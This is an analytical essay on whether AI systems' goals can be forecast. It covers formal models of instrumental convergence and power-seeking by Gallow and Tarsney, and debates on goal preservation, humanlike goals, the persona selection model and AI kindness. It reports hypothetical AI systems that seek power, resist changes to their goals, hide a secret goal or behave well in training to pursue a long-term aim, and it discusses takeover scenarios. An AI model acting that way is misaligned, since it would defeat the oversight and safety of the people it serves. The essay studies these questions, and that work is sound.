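Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three or more acts, however, one can be more likely than the others to be the best. Gallow therefore uses a weak test for convergence. An act passes if the agent's chance of choosing it from *n* acts is greater than 1/*n*, even if the agent will probably choose something else.

Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, while another could lead to any of 100 worlds with equal probability. The second act's expected utility is an average of 100 unrelated numbers, so it will usually be close to the middle. The first act's expected utility is a single number, which is more often very high or very low. When there are several acts to choose from, the best one is likely to have a very high expected utility, which favors the more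 predictable acts. This result requires the further assumption that the worlds' utilities are normally distributed. The effect can be small. In one of his illustrations, the agent chooses the most predictable of three acts about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. In one case, an agent can either keep its present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will certainly choose *a*. He lets the agent care whether its desires change, so there are three outcomes: keeping them and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent wants most, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

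The same reasoning implies a bias towards having more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If its desires are random, it takes the first prize only if that is its favourite of the five, so it has an 80% chance of waiting.

Gallow's results support only one of the five goals on Bostrom's list, the preservation of final goals. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. An agent that enhances its own mind may even leave more to chance, because it can't tell in advance what it will choose afterwards. And the bias towards more choices can work against survival. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with playing than with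 stopping, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

This strange prediction follows from how the model treats death. The agent's desires are about entire worlds, so a world in which it dies early is as likely to be its favourite as any other. That is a consistent way to represent complete ignorance about what an agent wants, but few people who expect AI systems to protect themselves have such an agent in mind.

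### Whether the model leaves out the relevant actions

A reader of a draft of the paper objected that none of its models includes an action like improving technology, which helps an agent achieve more later. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent can edit over a million steps. The agent could make a small edit at every step, or spend the first step on technology that makes all its later edits larger. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, nearly all of the best plans could begin with the technology. Gallow replied that his results cover every decision, including this one. He said that the bias towards more choices would favor a plan to gain power, but the bias against leaving things to chance might count against it, and he had no idea which would be stronger in the reader's example.

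A smaller example makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose an agent can either make a tool or not, and then has ten possible moves either way. With the tool, the ten moves lead to ten different results. Without it, five moves lead to one result and five to another, so there are 12 possible results. If the agent cares only about the result, and is equally likely to want any of the 12 most, the probability that it makes the tool is 10/12, or about 83%. This holds even though the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans with different results.

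If the agent can also care about how it got there, it can have desires about 20 complete histories, ten with the tool and ten without. When these desires are unrelated, as in Gallow's model, the probability of making the tool falls to 50%, because the agent may arbitrarily prefer one sequence of moves to another that leads to the same place.

So the dispute depends on whether an agent values similar histories similarly. An agent that wants to compute digits of pi will be nearly indifferent between two histories in which it computes the same number of digits, and most goals that people worry about are like this. The critic is probably right that tools and resources would be useful to such agents. But this defence of the forecast assumes that the agent cares mainly about results, which is a little information about its final goals, and the forecast was supposed to need none.

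### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney wants a result more precise than Bostrom's informal argument and more general than the theorems about reinforcement learning. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance selects one with a fixed probability, and every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice, and so determines the probability of each outcome. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. Informally, a position in the tree gives an agent more power when the agent can bring about a wider range of lotteries from it.

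The agent has a utility function, a number for each outcome, and picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. Tarsney represents ignorance about its final goals by drawing the utility function at random, under three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability unchanged, so no outcome is favoured in advance.
- Every region of possible utility functions has some probability.
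- The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

He doesn't require the utilities to be independent of each other, as Gallow does, or to follow any particular distribution.

A ranking of positions can then be convergent in three senses. It is weakly convergent if, given a choice between two positions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

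Tarsney's simplest notion of power is inclusion. Position X gives more power than Y if it offers every lottery that Y does and at least one more. He proves that this kind of power is strictly but not absolutely convergent (his Proposition 1), meaning that the agent chooses X over Y with probability above one half but below 1. X can't be worse than Y, because it offers whichever lottery the agent would have chosen from Y. For some utility functions, one of the extra lotteries is best, so the agent chooses X. For the rest, it may be indifferent and pick at random.

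A stricter notion of power requires Y's lotteries to lie in the interior of X's. Starting from any lottery that Y offers, X then allows a small shift of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that isn't indifferent prefers some outcome to another, so it would always want one of these shifts. This kind of power is absolutely convergent (Proposition 2), and such an agent would take at least some small risk to get it.

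These results are close to the claim that more is better. Gallow had already complained that if power just means the ability to achieve your ends at no cost, it is valuable only in the way free birthday candles are. Tarsney grants that his proofs are elementary but argues that they support several of the drives on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery either, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney considers the case for money and energy weaker because it assumes that they help with every possible end.

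Tarsney finds support for survival and Gallow finds none, although both begin with random desires, because they differ on what counts as the same outcome. If "the agent dies" and "the agent survives and does nothing" can lead to the same outcomes, survival allows every outcome that death does, plus others. If the agent might care about the difference between the two, each option allows an outcome that the other does not. Tarsney makes the first assumption and describes it as an idealisation. It is reasonable for an agent whose goal concerns paperclips or digits of pi.

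The larger difficulty is that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so one position rarely includes everything that another offers. Tarsney therefore tries notions of power that consider only how much influence an agent has, regardless of which outcomes it can influence. On the first, position X gives more power than position Y if, after relabelling the outcomes, X includes all of Y's lotteries and more. Power in this sense is only weakly convergent (Proposition 3).

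He shows why with a choice involving three outcomes. Going up gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes in the lottery from going up, going down offers that lottery and one more. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down without it.

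Combining relabelling with the stricter requirement about interiors restores strict convergence (Proposition 4). A random agent is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, though some agents won't. For example, an agent that cares only about the first outcome may prefer a position with few options over one with many if only the former makes that outcome likely.

### Agents that are easy or hard to please

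All four of these notions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that if we know only that a random agent's utilities meet the three conditions, no complete ranking can guarantee that the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions and equally likely to choose either when they are tied.

The proof uses a choice between two options, illustrated here with three outcomes. Option A lets the agent remove one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

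Suppose the agent is easy to please and gives the outcomes utilities of 0, 1 and 1. Option A lets it remove the bad outcome, for an expected utility of 1. Option B lets it raise the probability of one good outcome to 3/5, for an expected utility of 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so it chooses A. An agent that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, can get only 1/2 from A because one bad outcome remains. It can get 3/5 from B, so it chooses B.

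We can make these predictions without knowing which outcomes an agent likes. The first agent chooses A whichever outcome it dislikes, and the second chooses B whichever outcome it wants. The choice depends on how many outcomes the agent is happy with. A random agent will almost certainly choose A if nearly all the probability is on agents of the first kind, and B if nearly all of it is on agents of the second kind. Both distributions can meet Tarsney's conditions.

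For an agent in between, we can set the utility of its worst outcome at 0, its best at 1 and the remaining one at *m*. Option A gives (1 + *m*)/2 and option B gives (3 + *m*)/5, so the agent prefers A when *m* is greater than 1/3. If we assumed that each utility was drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, *m* would be equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, and the agent would choose A two-thirds of the time. That figure depends on the assumed distribution and doesn't follow from ignorance of the agent's goal alone.

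Measuring power with a single number does not avoid the problem. Tarsney considers a measure that averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set. In the example above, option A scores 0.6875 and option B scores 0.65, so A gives more power by this measure, but an agent that is hard to please still chooses B. The ability to avoid a disaster and the ability to secure a rare prize are both kinds of power, and which one an agent seeks depends on its goal.

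### Near-absolute power and a world of rivals

The forecast is more informative when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for the agent, because it can then bring about its favourite outcome, whatever that is. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because slightly changing the available lotteries changes their expected utility only slightly.

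We can add absolute power to the three-outcome example as option C, which gives both agents an expected utility of 1. The hard-to-please agent could otherwise get at most 3/5, so it would try for C even if failure meant a utility of 0, as long as its chance of success was above 60%. The easy-to-please agent already gets 1 from option A, so it would take no risk to get C. This matches Tarsney's qualification that near-absolute power will tempt most such agents unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large.

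If rivals could resist and the chance of success were 10%, neither agent in the example would try. Tarsney notes that in a world like ours even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power, and seeking power usually brings serious risks and rules out other things a person might want, such as a quiet private life. If future AI systems are in a similar position, he thinks the convergence of instrumental goals may be of relatively little help in predicting what they will do. The forecast therefore depends on how capable the system is compared with everyone else. Bostrom's argument about resources also works best for what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals.

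Seeking power for oneself doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings but would each give way if anyone suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open when an agent with unknown goals would have reason to disempower the others.

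An agent might also simply dislike seeking power, even where it would help, so no forecast could be certain. But someone who knows nothing about the agent's preferences has no more reason to expect this dislike than an attraction to power, so Tarsney suggests that agents might still choose power more often than not. This reasoning applies only while we know nothing about the agent's preferences. Developers who train systems to avoid acquiring power are trying to make the dislike much more likely than the attraction, and Tarsney doesn't address whether they will succeed.

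### Whether an agent must preserve its goals

Gallow's results support only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of final goals. Tarsney's results don't bear on that item, because he assumes that agents are certain their utilities will never change. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by a group of philosophers including Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, only to take the necessary means to the goals it has. Once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so there is never a time at which it fails to achieve a goal it has at that time.

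A critic tested the argument on an example adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and leave the wall unfinished. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so stopping isn't irrational. The critic argues that she was irrational earlier, when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall blue then and knew she wouldn't finish it unless she pressed the button.

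The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that an agent is normally irrational if it makes sure it will later lack the means to its goal, but it makes an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent then fails only after it no longer has the goal. The critic replies that the agent is irrational because it refuses a necessary means, not because it later fails. This seems right. If Marian had poured away her paint on the first day, she would have been irrational when she poured it. It is hard to see why throwing away her goal should be different, when she can foresee that the wall will be left unfinished either way.

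Other readers suspected that the argument applies only to short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips today, but one also makes the agent want cakes instead of paperclips from tomorrow. An agent that counts only today's paperclips is indifferent. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime rejects the change, because it judges tomorrow by the goal it has now. A third kind of agent might judge each day by whatever goal it will have on that day. One reader pointed out that such an agent would want to give itself very easy goals.

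One of the paper's co-authors replied that the argument does not depend on short-sightedness and does not predict what agents will do. The co-author agreed that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and claimed only that giving it up is not irrational. This does little to weaken a probabilistic forecast, which needs agents to keep their goals in most cases, whether or not rationality requires it. The same reader argued that AI systems are likely to judge the future by their present goals because humans roughly do so, and because nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. The co-author found this plausible but noted that it relies on what AI systems will probably be like, whereas the convergence thesis was supposed to cover even a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

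### How much the forecaster must know

If one position offers everything another does and more, a forecaster needs to know only that the agent maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Few real choices are like this. For the rest, the forecaster also needs to know something about the structure of the final goal: whether the agent cares only about results or also about how it reaches them, how many outcomes would satisfy it, how far into the future its goal extends and which drawbacks it minds. As with the system that likes bright colours, knowing these things doesn't tell the forecaster what the goal is.

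The 97% in the example with 100 goals can't come from ignorance alone. A high figure is defensible across many goals for an agent that could take control with little risk, provided the goals are hard to satisfy and concern results. The same goals might support a much lower figure if the agent could easily lose what it has. A low figure can still matter, and Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

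He also avoids claiming that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones. Real systems might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power, or values close enough to ours that their power would do no harm. Evidence about how developers trained a system could therefore indicate that it is more or less likely to seek power than the theorems suggest.

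## Predicting whether an AI's goals stay near human concepts

Many people expect a system that has learned from human writing to want recognisably human things, and the harmless values that Tarsney allows for seem more likely in such a system than in an agent with random desires. But "humanlike goals" can mean several things, and evidence that a system will have them in one sense may not be evidence that it will have them in another.

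### Having a concept, wanting it and being good for people

Someone who predicts that an AI's goals will stay near human concepts may mean only that the system has those concepts, meaning that it contains something that corresponds to honesty, pain or friendship and can use these ideas to predict what people will do. A different forecast is that its goals are near human concepts, so that people could accurately describe them in terms they already use. A third is that people would fare well if a powerful system pursued its goals.

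A system can have human concepts without having goals near them. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI system that wants 200 things, none of them humanlike. It cares about symmetry, though not in a particularly human sense, and it wants code to use memory elegantly because that instinct once served a goal it has since outgrown. Such a system could still explain human ideas of beauty as well as any art critic if doing so helped it get what it wants.

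Goals near human concepts can also be terrible for people. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen retells a thought experiment that Yudkowsky published in 2011, in reply to a proposal to program a superintelligence to maximise human happiness. The system learns that happy people tend to smile, uses the number of smiling faces to measure happiness, and fills the universe with tiny molecular smileys. The goal of making as many smiling faces as possible is easy to understand, but pursuing it this way would kill everyone.

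A system's goal can be near human concepts even when the system has hardly any concepts of its own. Stockfish has no model of people, but anyone who knows the rules of chess can understand that its goal is to win.

### Where human concepts could come from

A language model first learns to predict how documents continue, and much of what people write is about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) describes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue this story well, a model has to keep track of what Linda believes, what David wants and what the story's author is likely to do with them. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards it for learning concepts like ambition and betrayal.

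Heylighen goes further and argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge. He defines values as systematic preferences and points out that most of ours are implicit, so nobody could write them all down for a programmer. In his view, a model can still learn them from text, and it uses them to work out what is relevant to a request. But he also thinks language models have no goals of their own and take their goals from the user's prompt. His argument supports the claim that models have human concepts, and perhaps that they apply human standards to the tasks people give them. We can't infer from it what goals a system would have if its developers trained it to pursue long projects without waiting for prompts.

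A system might also arrive at human concepts without reading about them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that short summaries of most physical systems are enough to predict their effects at a distance, that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds would discover and use approximately the same ones. For example, a litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, but predicting how it will affect anything at a distance requires only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, because the details of how each molecule moves quickly stop mattering. If Wentworth is right, a system trained only on silent video would still learn something like our concept of a tree.

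The hypothesis is about which concepts a system has. It also makes the system's goals more likely to stay near human concepts, since a system whose concepts all matched ours could hardly have a goal that we couldn't express. But a capable system may also have many concepts that we lack, and its goals could involve those. The hypothesis is also more convincing for trees and temperature than for fairness or consent, because a learner that never met people would have little use for a summary of what people owe each other.

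Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, gives a further reason to expect similarity. In a 2023 reply to an interview with Yudkowsky, he objects to Yudkowsky's picture of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. He argues that we can infer little from the size of this space, because the minds that developers could build soon would occupy a minuscule part of it. Few learning methods work well, he argues, and those that do resemble the brain's, while nearly all the large bodies of training data come from human text. Like Shulman's objection about humour, the argument relies on the process that produces minds, so it would be weaker if a developer found a very different way to train capable systems.

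### Pope's objection to the comparison with evolution

Pope's best-known argument is about the comparison between training and natural selection. Yudkowsky often points out that natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the success of one's genes in later generations) but produced people who care about other things. Pope thinks we should expect this result from natural selection, for reasons that don't apply to AI.

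Natural selection acts on the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process and the circuits that make some experiences rewarding. Each person's brain then acquires its own values during life, and selection can't adjust those values directly. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness for reward circuits to connect to, so selection couldn't favour circuits that made people care about it. Pope compares instilling that goal through selection to steering a plane to a particular airport when you can choose only the shape of its body at takeoff and don't know where the airport is.

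Gradient descent, by contrast, acts directly on what the network has learned. By the time developers train a language model to behave well, it already has a concept of what people value, so they can reward behaviour that expresses that concept. Pope adds that a behaviour is easier to instil when there are many examples of it. Yudkowsky had said that it would be hard to make an AI system copy a strawberry down to the cells without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope replies that nobody has ever recorded a person making such a copy, while human writing contains many examples of people acting on human values.

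If this is right, training can produce goals near human concepts more easily than the squirrel story suggests. But this is weaker support for the claim that those goals will be good for people. If the network contains the right concept, training can attach the system's motives to it. However, being helpful and winning approval are both human concepts, and the same record of rewards can fit either.

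Pope also argues that ancestral and modern humans are a poor model of a system before and after deployment. People who like ice cream today grew up with it, ate it, found it rewarding and came to want more. They did not form their tastes in the ancestral environment and then encounter ice cream. Ancestral and modern humans are thus different learners with similar starting points but different experiences, and such learners will usually differ more than one learner does in two situations. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions. He grants that this may not be easy, since developers often use a learned measure of reward and don't know exactly what it rewards.

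The lesson is most reassuring for a system that stops learning when its developers release it. A system that keeps learning from its successes after release will be in much the same position as the child with the ice cream, and its developers may no longer choose its rewards.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues give a more specific account, called the persona selection model, of how a language model comes to have humanlike motives. During the first phase of training, the network learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and the AI systems of science fiction. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". On this account, the further training selects and refines one of these characters, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. Marks and colleagues credit several other writers with earlier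 versions of the idea.

Some of their evidence comes from odd behaviour that no one is likely to have trained for. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the products in person, and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training encouraged this. The paperclip maximiser is a common example in writing about dangerous AI, and the network apparently drew on it to give an AI character a secret goal.

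Marks and colleagues also cite research showing that some features inside a network are active when it reads text in which people are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When researchers strengthen one of these features, the Assistant behaves in the corresponding way. This suggests that the network uses the same concepts for the Assistant as for the people it has read about. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from the first phase of training may be easier to interpret than ones learned later, in which case researchers would find a disproportionate number of the carried-over features.

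Marks and colleagues give the most direct support for the claim that a system's goals will be near human concepts. They expect dangerous behaviour to have familiar causes, such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment. Their prediction allows for goals that are bad for people, since even a megalomaniac's goals are easy to describe.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the model explains. On one extreme view, the network is an alien creature with its own goals, and it plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves them. On the opposite view, the network is like the laws of physics in a simulated world, and only the characters in that world have goals. On an intermediate view, training might add a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. For example, if developers rewarded a system for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to switch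 to whichever character each user found most engaging, even if none of the characters cared about engagement. The system would then have a goal that belongs to no character, but people could still easily state that goal.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues hints that the Assistant's preferences can affect what the network writes for the user. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice problem if a coin lands heads, and a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message broke off just before the user announced the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, some with the sides swapped, the model favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the same network before its Assistant training usually gave both results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues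 don't think such observations settle which view is right, and the preference in this case is an ordinary one.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the opposing view in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, which compares a language model to an actress. They argue that we shouldn't expect a system that learns to imitate any of a vast number of people on request to become much like any one of them. Marks and colleagues could accept this about the network and still maintain that the goals belong to the character it plays. The two sides disagree about whether the network has goals of its own.

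Whether an AI's goals stay near human concepts may depend on how developers train it. Networks that learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning, with no human examples, became better than any human, so a network can learn to pursue a goal without borrowing a human character. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would give non-human motives more opportunity to develop. They have the impression that the persona selection model did not become a weaker guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training, but they didn't measure this. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thinks today's language models are basically fine because they learned by imitating people, but he worries about later systems, in which he expects imitation to matter much less.

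### Knowing what people value without valuing it

The main argument against nearness is that advanced systems will understand human welfare very well but may not care about it, as a successful con artist understands his victims without caring about them. In an online discussion, one defender of Yudkowsky's view explained why training might produce this result. A system that misunderstands people will make wrong predictions about them, and the same flaw in its reasoning will probably cause failures in economics and biology too. Wrong preferences don't cause such failures, since a system that wants digits of pi can be just as good at economics as one that wants people to flourish.

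In the defender's example, the developers want a system to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, and it makes diamonds because it expects this to get it more digits of pi. Nothing in its training record distinguishes it from a system with the intended goal. The example resembles Bostrom's agent that promotes human welfare only to get more digits. A partly correct goal does not necessarily help either. A system that has learned half of the skills it needs has reason to acquire the other half, but one that has come to like carbon atoms is under no pressure to start liking diamonds in particular.

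A critic replied that developers decide what training penalises. If half of the training examples test how a system treats people, then training will penalise bad conduct as much as false beliefs. The critic also argued that further training will correct half-learned values. Suppose a system has learned never to lie, but not that one may lie to Nazis about who is hiding in the attic. It will still make mistakes, and training will penalise them until it learns the exception.

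The critic is right about conduct, since a developer can penalise any behaviour that shows up in training. But the system in the diamond example already behaves perfectly, so more of the same training would not change its goal. The example shows that such a system is possible. To show that it is likely, one would have to argue that training tends to produce systems that already have some long-term goal and behave well in order to achieve it, which is a prediction about the kind of motive a system will have.

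### Drives that need not recur or last

Another argument against nearness is that human drives are only one way of doing useful work. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a system could estimate the value of a piece of information instead of feeling curious. Suppose digging up an odd patch of ground takes 1 unit of effort and has a 1% chance of revealing something worth 200 units. The expected return is 2 units, which is more than the effort, so the system digs. If it had noticed that strange noises often turn out to be important, it could adopt a policy of checking them, even without knowing what it might find.

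They treat boredom the same way. Imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. It might spend a million years and the resources of a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once it expected almost no improvement from further trials, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that one kind until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, and it would not care. Its goal is very close to human concepts, but it lacks the human drive for variety.

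Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind without such drives would have no reason to add them, since agents tend to protect the goals they have. An AI system that wants only titanium cubes would make fewer cubes if it rebuilt itself to seek happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this outcome is certain, and allow that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

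The argument works best for a mind that starts without human drives. A language model starts by imitating people who have them, so Yudkowsky and Soares also need to explain why the drives would go away. They suggest that an AI system with a basic drive of curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation. The system might do so if it valued curiosity only as a means to other goals, but if it valued discovery for its own sake, it would have the same reason to refuse as the cube-maker has to refuse the switch to happiness. The argument that agents protect their final goals is therefore hard to combine with a forecast that they will discard the humanlike ones.

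Reflection could still change a goal that the system never decided to discard. People sometimes start with ordinary sympathy, reason their way to a strict moral theory, and end up endorsing things that would once have appalled them. In the discussion of whether AI systems would be kind, one participant argued that a system with even a little kindness would avoid any process of self-improvement that ended in something horrifying. Another replied that such a process need not feel horrifying to whoever is going through it. A system might conclude, one plausible step at a time, that it should care about all possible minds and give no special weight to existing ones. It could then replace us with people it considered better. Because every step can be stated in human concepts, reflection may leave a goal near them and still make it much worse for people.

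### An AI that cares slightly about people

A system that controlled the resources of many galaxies could give humanity a wonderful life using a tiny fraction of them, so even a very weak concern for people might seem to be enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this hope by imagining a system that has picked up millions or billions of preferences from its training data. One is a preference for "free people getting what they want", and the system devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to it.

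Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an AI could care slightly about people in a great many ways, and that few of them lead to a future we would like. The AI might grant every human wish within a small budget of energy and matter, with no safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much people came to dislike them. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, a type of worm, because they are the most numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that these are examples and not predictions.

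They also argue that preferences interfere with each other. Many people want to preserve nature, but they would probably remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could. Similarly, a system that wanted to preserve humanity might want to edit us to suit its other preferences. So a system with some human values doesn't necessarily give even a little weight to all of them. In another thought experiment, a superintelligence has every human value except the desire for novelty, and it makes everyone relive the same best day forever.

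Yudkowsky and Soares think it should be possible in principle to build a system that wants to do what people mean, so that developers wouldn't have to write out every human value without a mistake. They doubt that anyone could build one with present methods.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, challenged this pessimism in a 2023 exchange with Soares. Soares had argued that wanting all kinds of minds to flourish is a human value that AI systems won't acquire automatically. Christiano accepted that and put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. But he objected to the suggestion that AI systems would care so little about us that they would use us for our atoms.

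He defined kindness, for the sake of argument, as caring whether existing weak agents get what they want. Humans are the only intelligent minds we have observed, and he thinks we would collectively spend well over a millionth of our resources on this. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that AI systems would spend less than a trillionth, and asked what justified such confidence that AI would be a million times less kind than people. Such a small amount of kindness takes almost no resources, so neither natural selection nor training would do much to remove it.

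Yudkowsky listed about ten circumstances that made humans kind, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of using empathy to understand others. Christiano thought the length of the list counted against Yudkowsky's conclusion. If so many different things can make a mind kinder, other minds will probably have some influences of their own. For example, AI systems learn to imitate people who are often kind, and their developers reward them for treating people well. Christiano allowed that arguments like Yudkowsky's could bring the probability of kindness down to 50% or somewhat lower, but not to nearly zero. He also agreed that a system would stop being kind if its developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious disadvantage.

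Soares answered that Christiano's kindness, which he renamed "pseudokindness", is too vague to be reassuring. He agreed that people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI system spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But he doubted that even humans are kind in this sense. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship whether or not it wanted to learn. Likewise, a system that cares slightly about satisfying our preferences may care more about something similar, and spend the trillionth on that instead.

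Christiano replied that ordinary people don't help others in ways those others hate. If a creature strongly objects to the help, a kind person tries something else, and avoiding murder doesn't require solving deep problems of philosophy. Soares was more worried about help that people would accept. They might approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset, like a teenager with the power to commit permanently to a foolish philosophy. After the exchange, Soares was somewhat more inclined to expect that an AI system with arbitrary goals would keep people around and alter them rather than kill them.

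A made-up calculation shows where the two disagree. Suppose that a system has a million unrelated preferences, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind. The probability that at least one of them is kind is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

This is Christiano's point that a mind with many messy preferences has many chances to be kind. Suppose people would welcome only one in a thousand kind preferences. The probability that the system has at least one of those is then about 0.1%. Neither man used these figures, and a real system's preferences would almost certainly be related to one another, but the example shows how much the result depends on the fraction of kind preferences that people would welcome.

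That fraction should be larger if the system's goals are near human concepts. The ordinary idea of helping someone already excludes granting a wish that kills them. A system that wanted to help people in this sense would therefore avoid the worst readings on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, though it might still give help that people approve of and later regret, which is the problem Soares raises. Christiano's estimate seems more reasonable for systems that get their motives from human examples. Soares's pessimism fits better if training leaves only a fragment of the idea, such as the urge to grant requests.

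Some human concepts are unpleasant. One reader asked why a system with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of the human enjoyment of having power over others or seeing an enemy suffer. Christiano found this entirely plausible. He had been arguing only against the idea that AI systems wouldn't care about us one way or the other.

### What a developer could do with the forecast

If a developer were confident that a system's goals would be near human concepts, it would know how to look for dangerous ones. Anthropic already monitors its models for internal signs of traits its researchers chose in advance, such as deception, but this works only for traits somebody has thought of. Marks and colleagues argue that if dangerous motives are familiar ones, researchers are more likely to have listed them, and there will be plenty of human text for learning what each motive looks like inside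 the network. The developer would also have a reason to add stories about admirable AI characters to the training data, as Marks and colleagues recommend.

The forecast would be much less useful for identifying the goal. With a vocabulary of 10,000 concepts, there are 10²⁰ possible five-concept sequences. Even if only one in a million made sense as a goal, people could state 100 trillion goals in five words, from curing diseases to covering the planet in smiling faces. The forecast would also leave open how much of the thing the system aims for and for how long. And since familiar motives may be the easiest to find inside a network, finding only familiar ones would not prove that there were no others.

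## What the proponents of unpredictability say can be predicted

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want things far removed from human concepts, but they say nobody can predict what those things will be. They would have no basis for forecasting that those goals will lead to human extinction if they thought, as some critics believe they do, that nobody can forecast anything about an AI system's goals.

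### Hard and easy calls

In a passage of the book that Quirk quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say that successful forecasting depends on finding "aspects of the future that become easy calls when viewed from the right angle". In their example, it is easy to predict whether an ice cube will melt but hard to predict where a particular molecule will end up.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a fine-grained prediction about AI and make a coarse one in a single sentence of their book. As Hanson quotes it, a mature system's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They decline to say what the preferences will be, but they are nearly certain that the preferences won't be aligned with ours.

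Elsewhere in the book, they likewise call the link between training and what an AI ends up caring about "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle", yet they predict that most powerful AI systems made by anything like current methods "would not choose to build a future full of happy, free people". Hanson quotes their phrase "strange alien purposes", as does Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal site Lawfare. On the official site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the AI will steer toward something that seems pointless and alien to us, and that our extinction would be a side effect.

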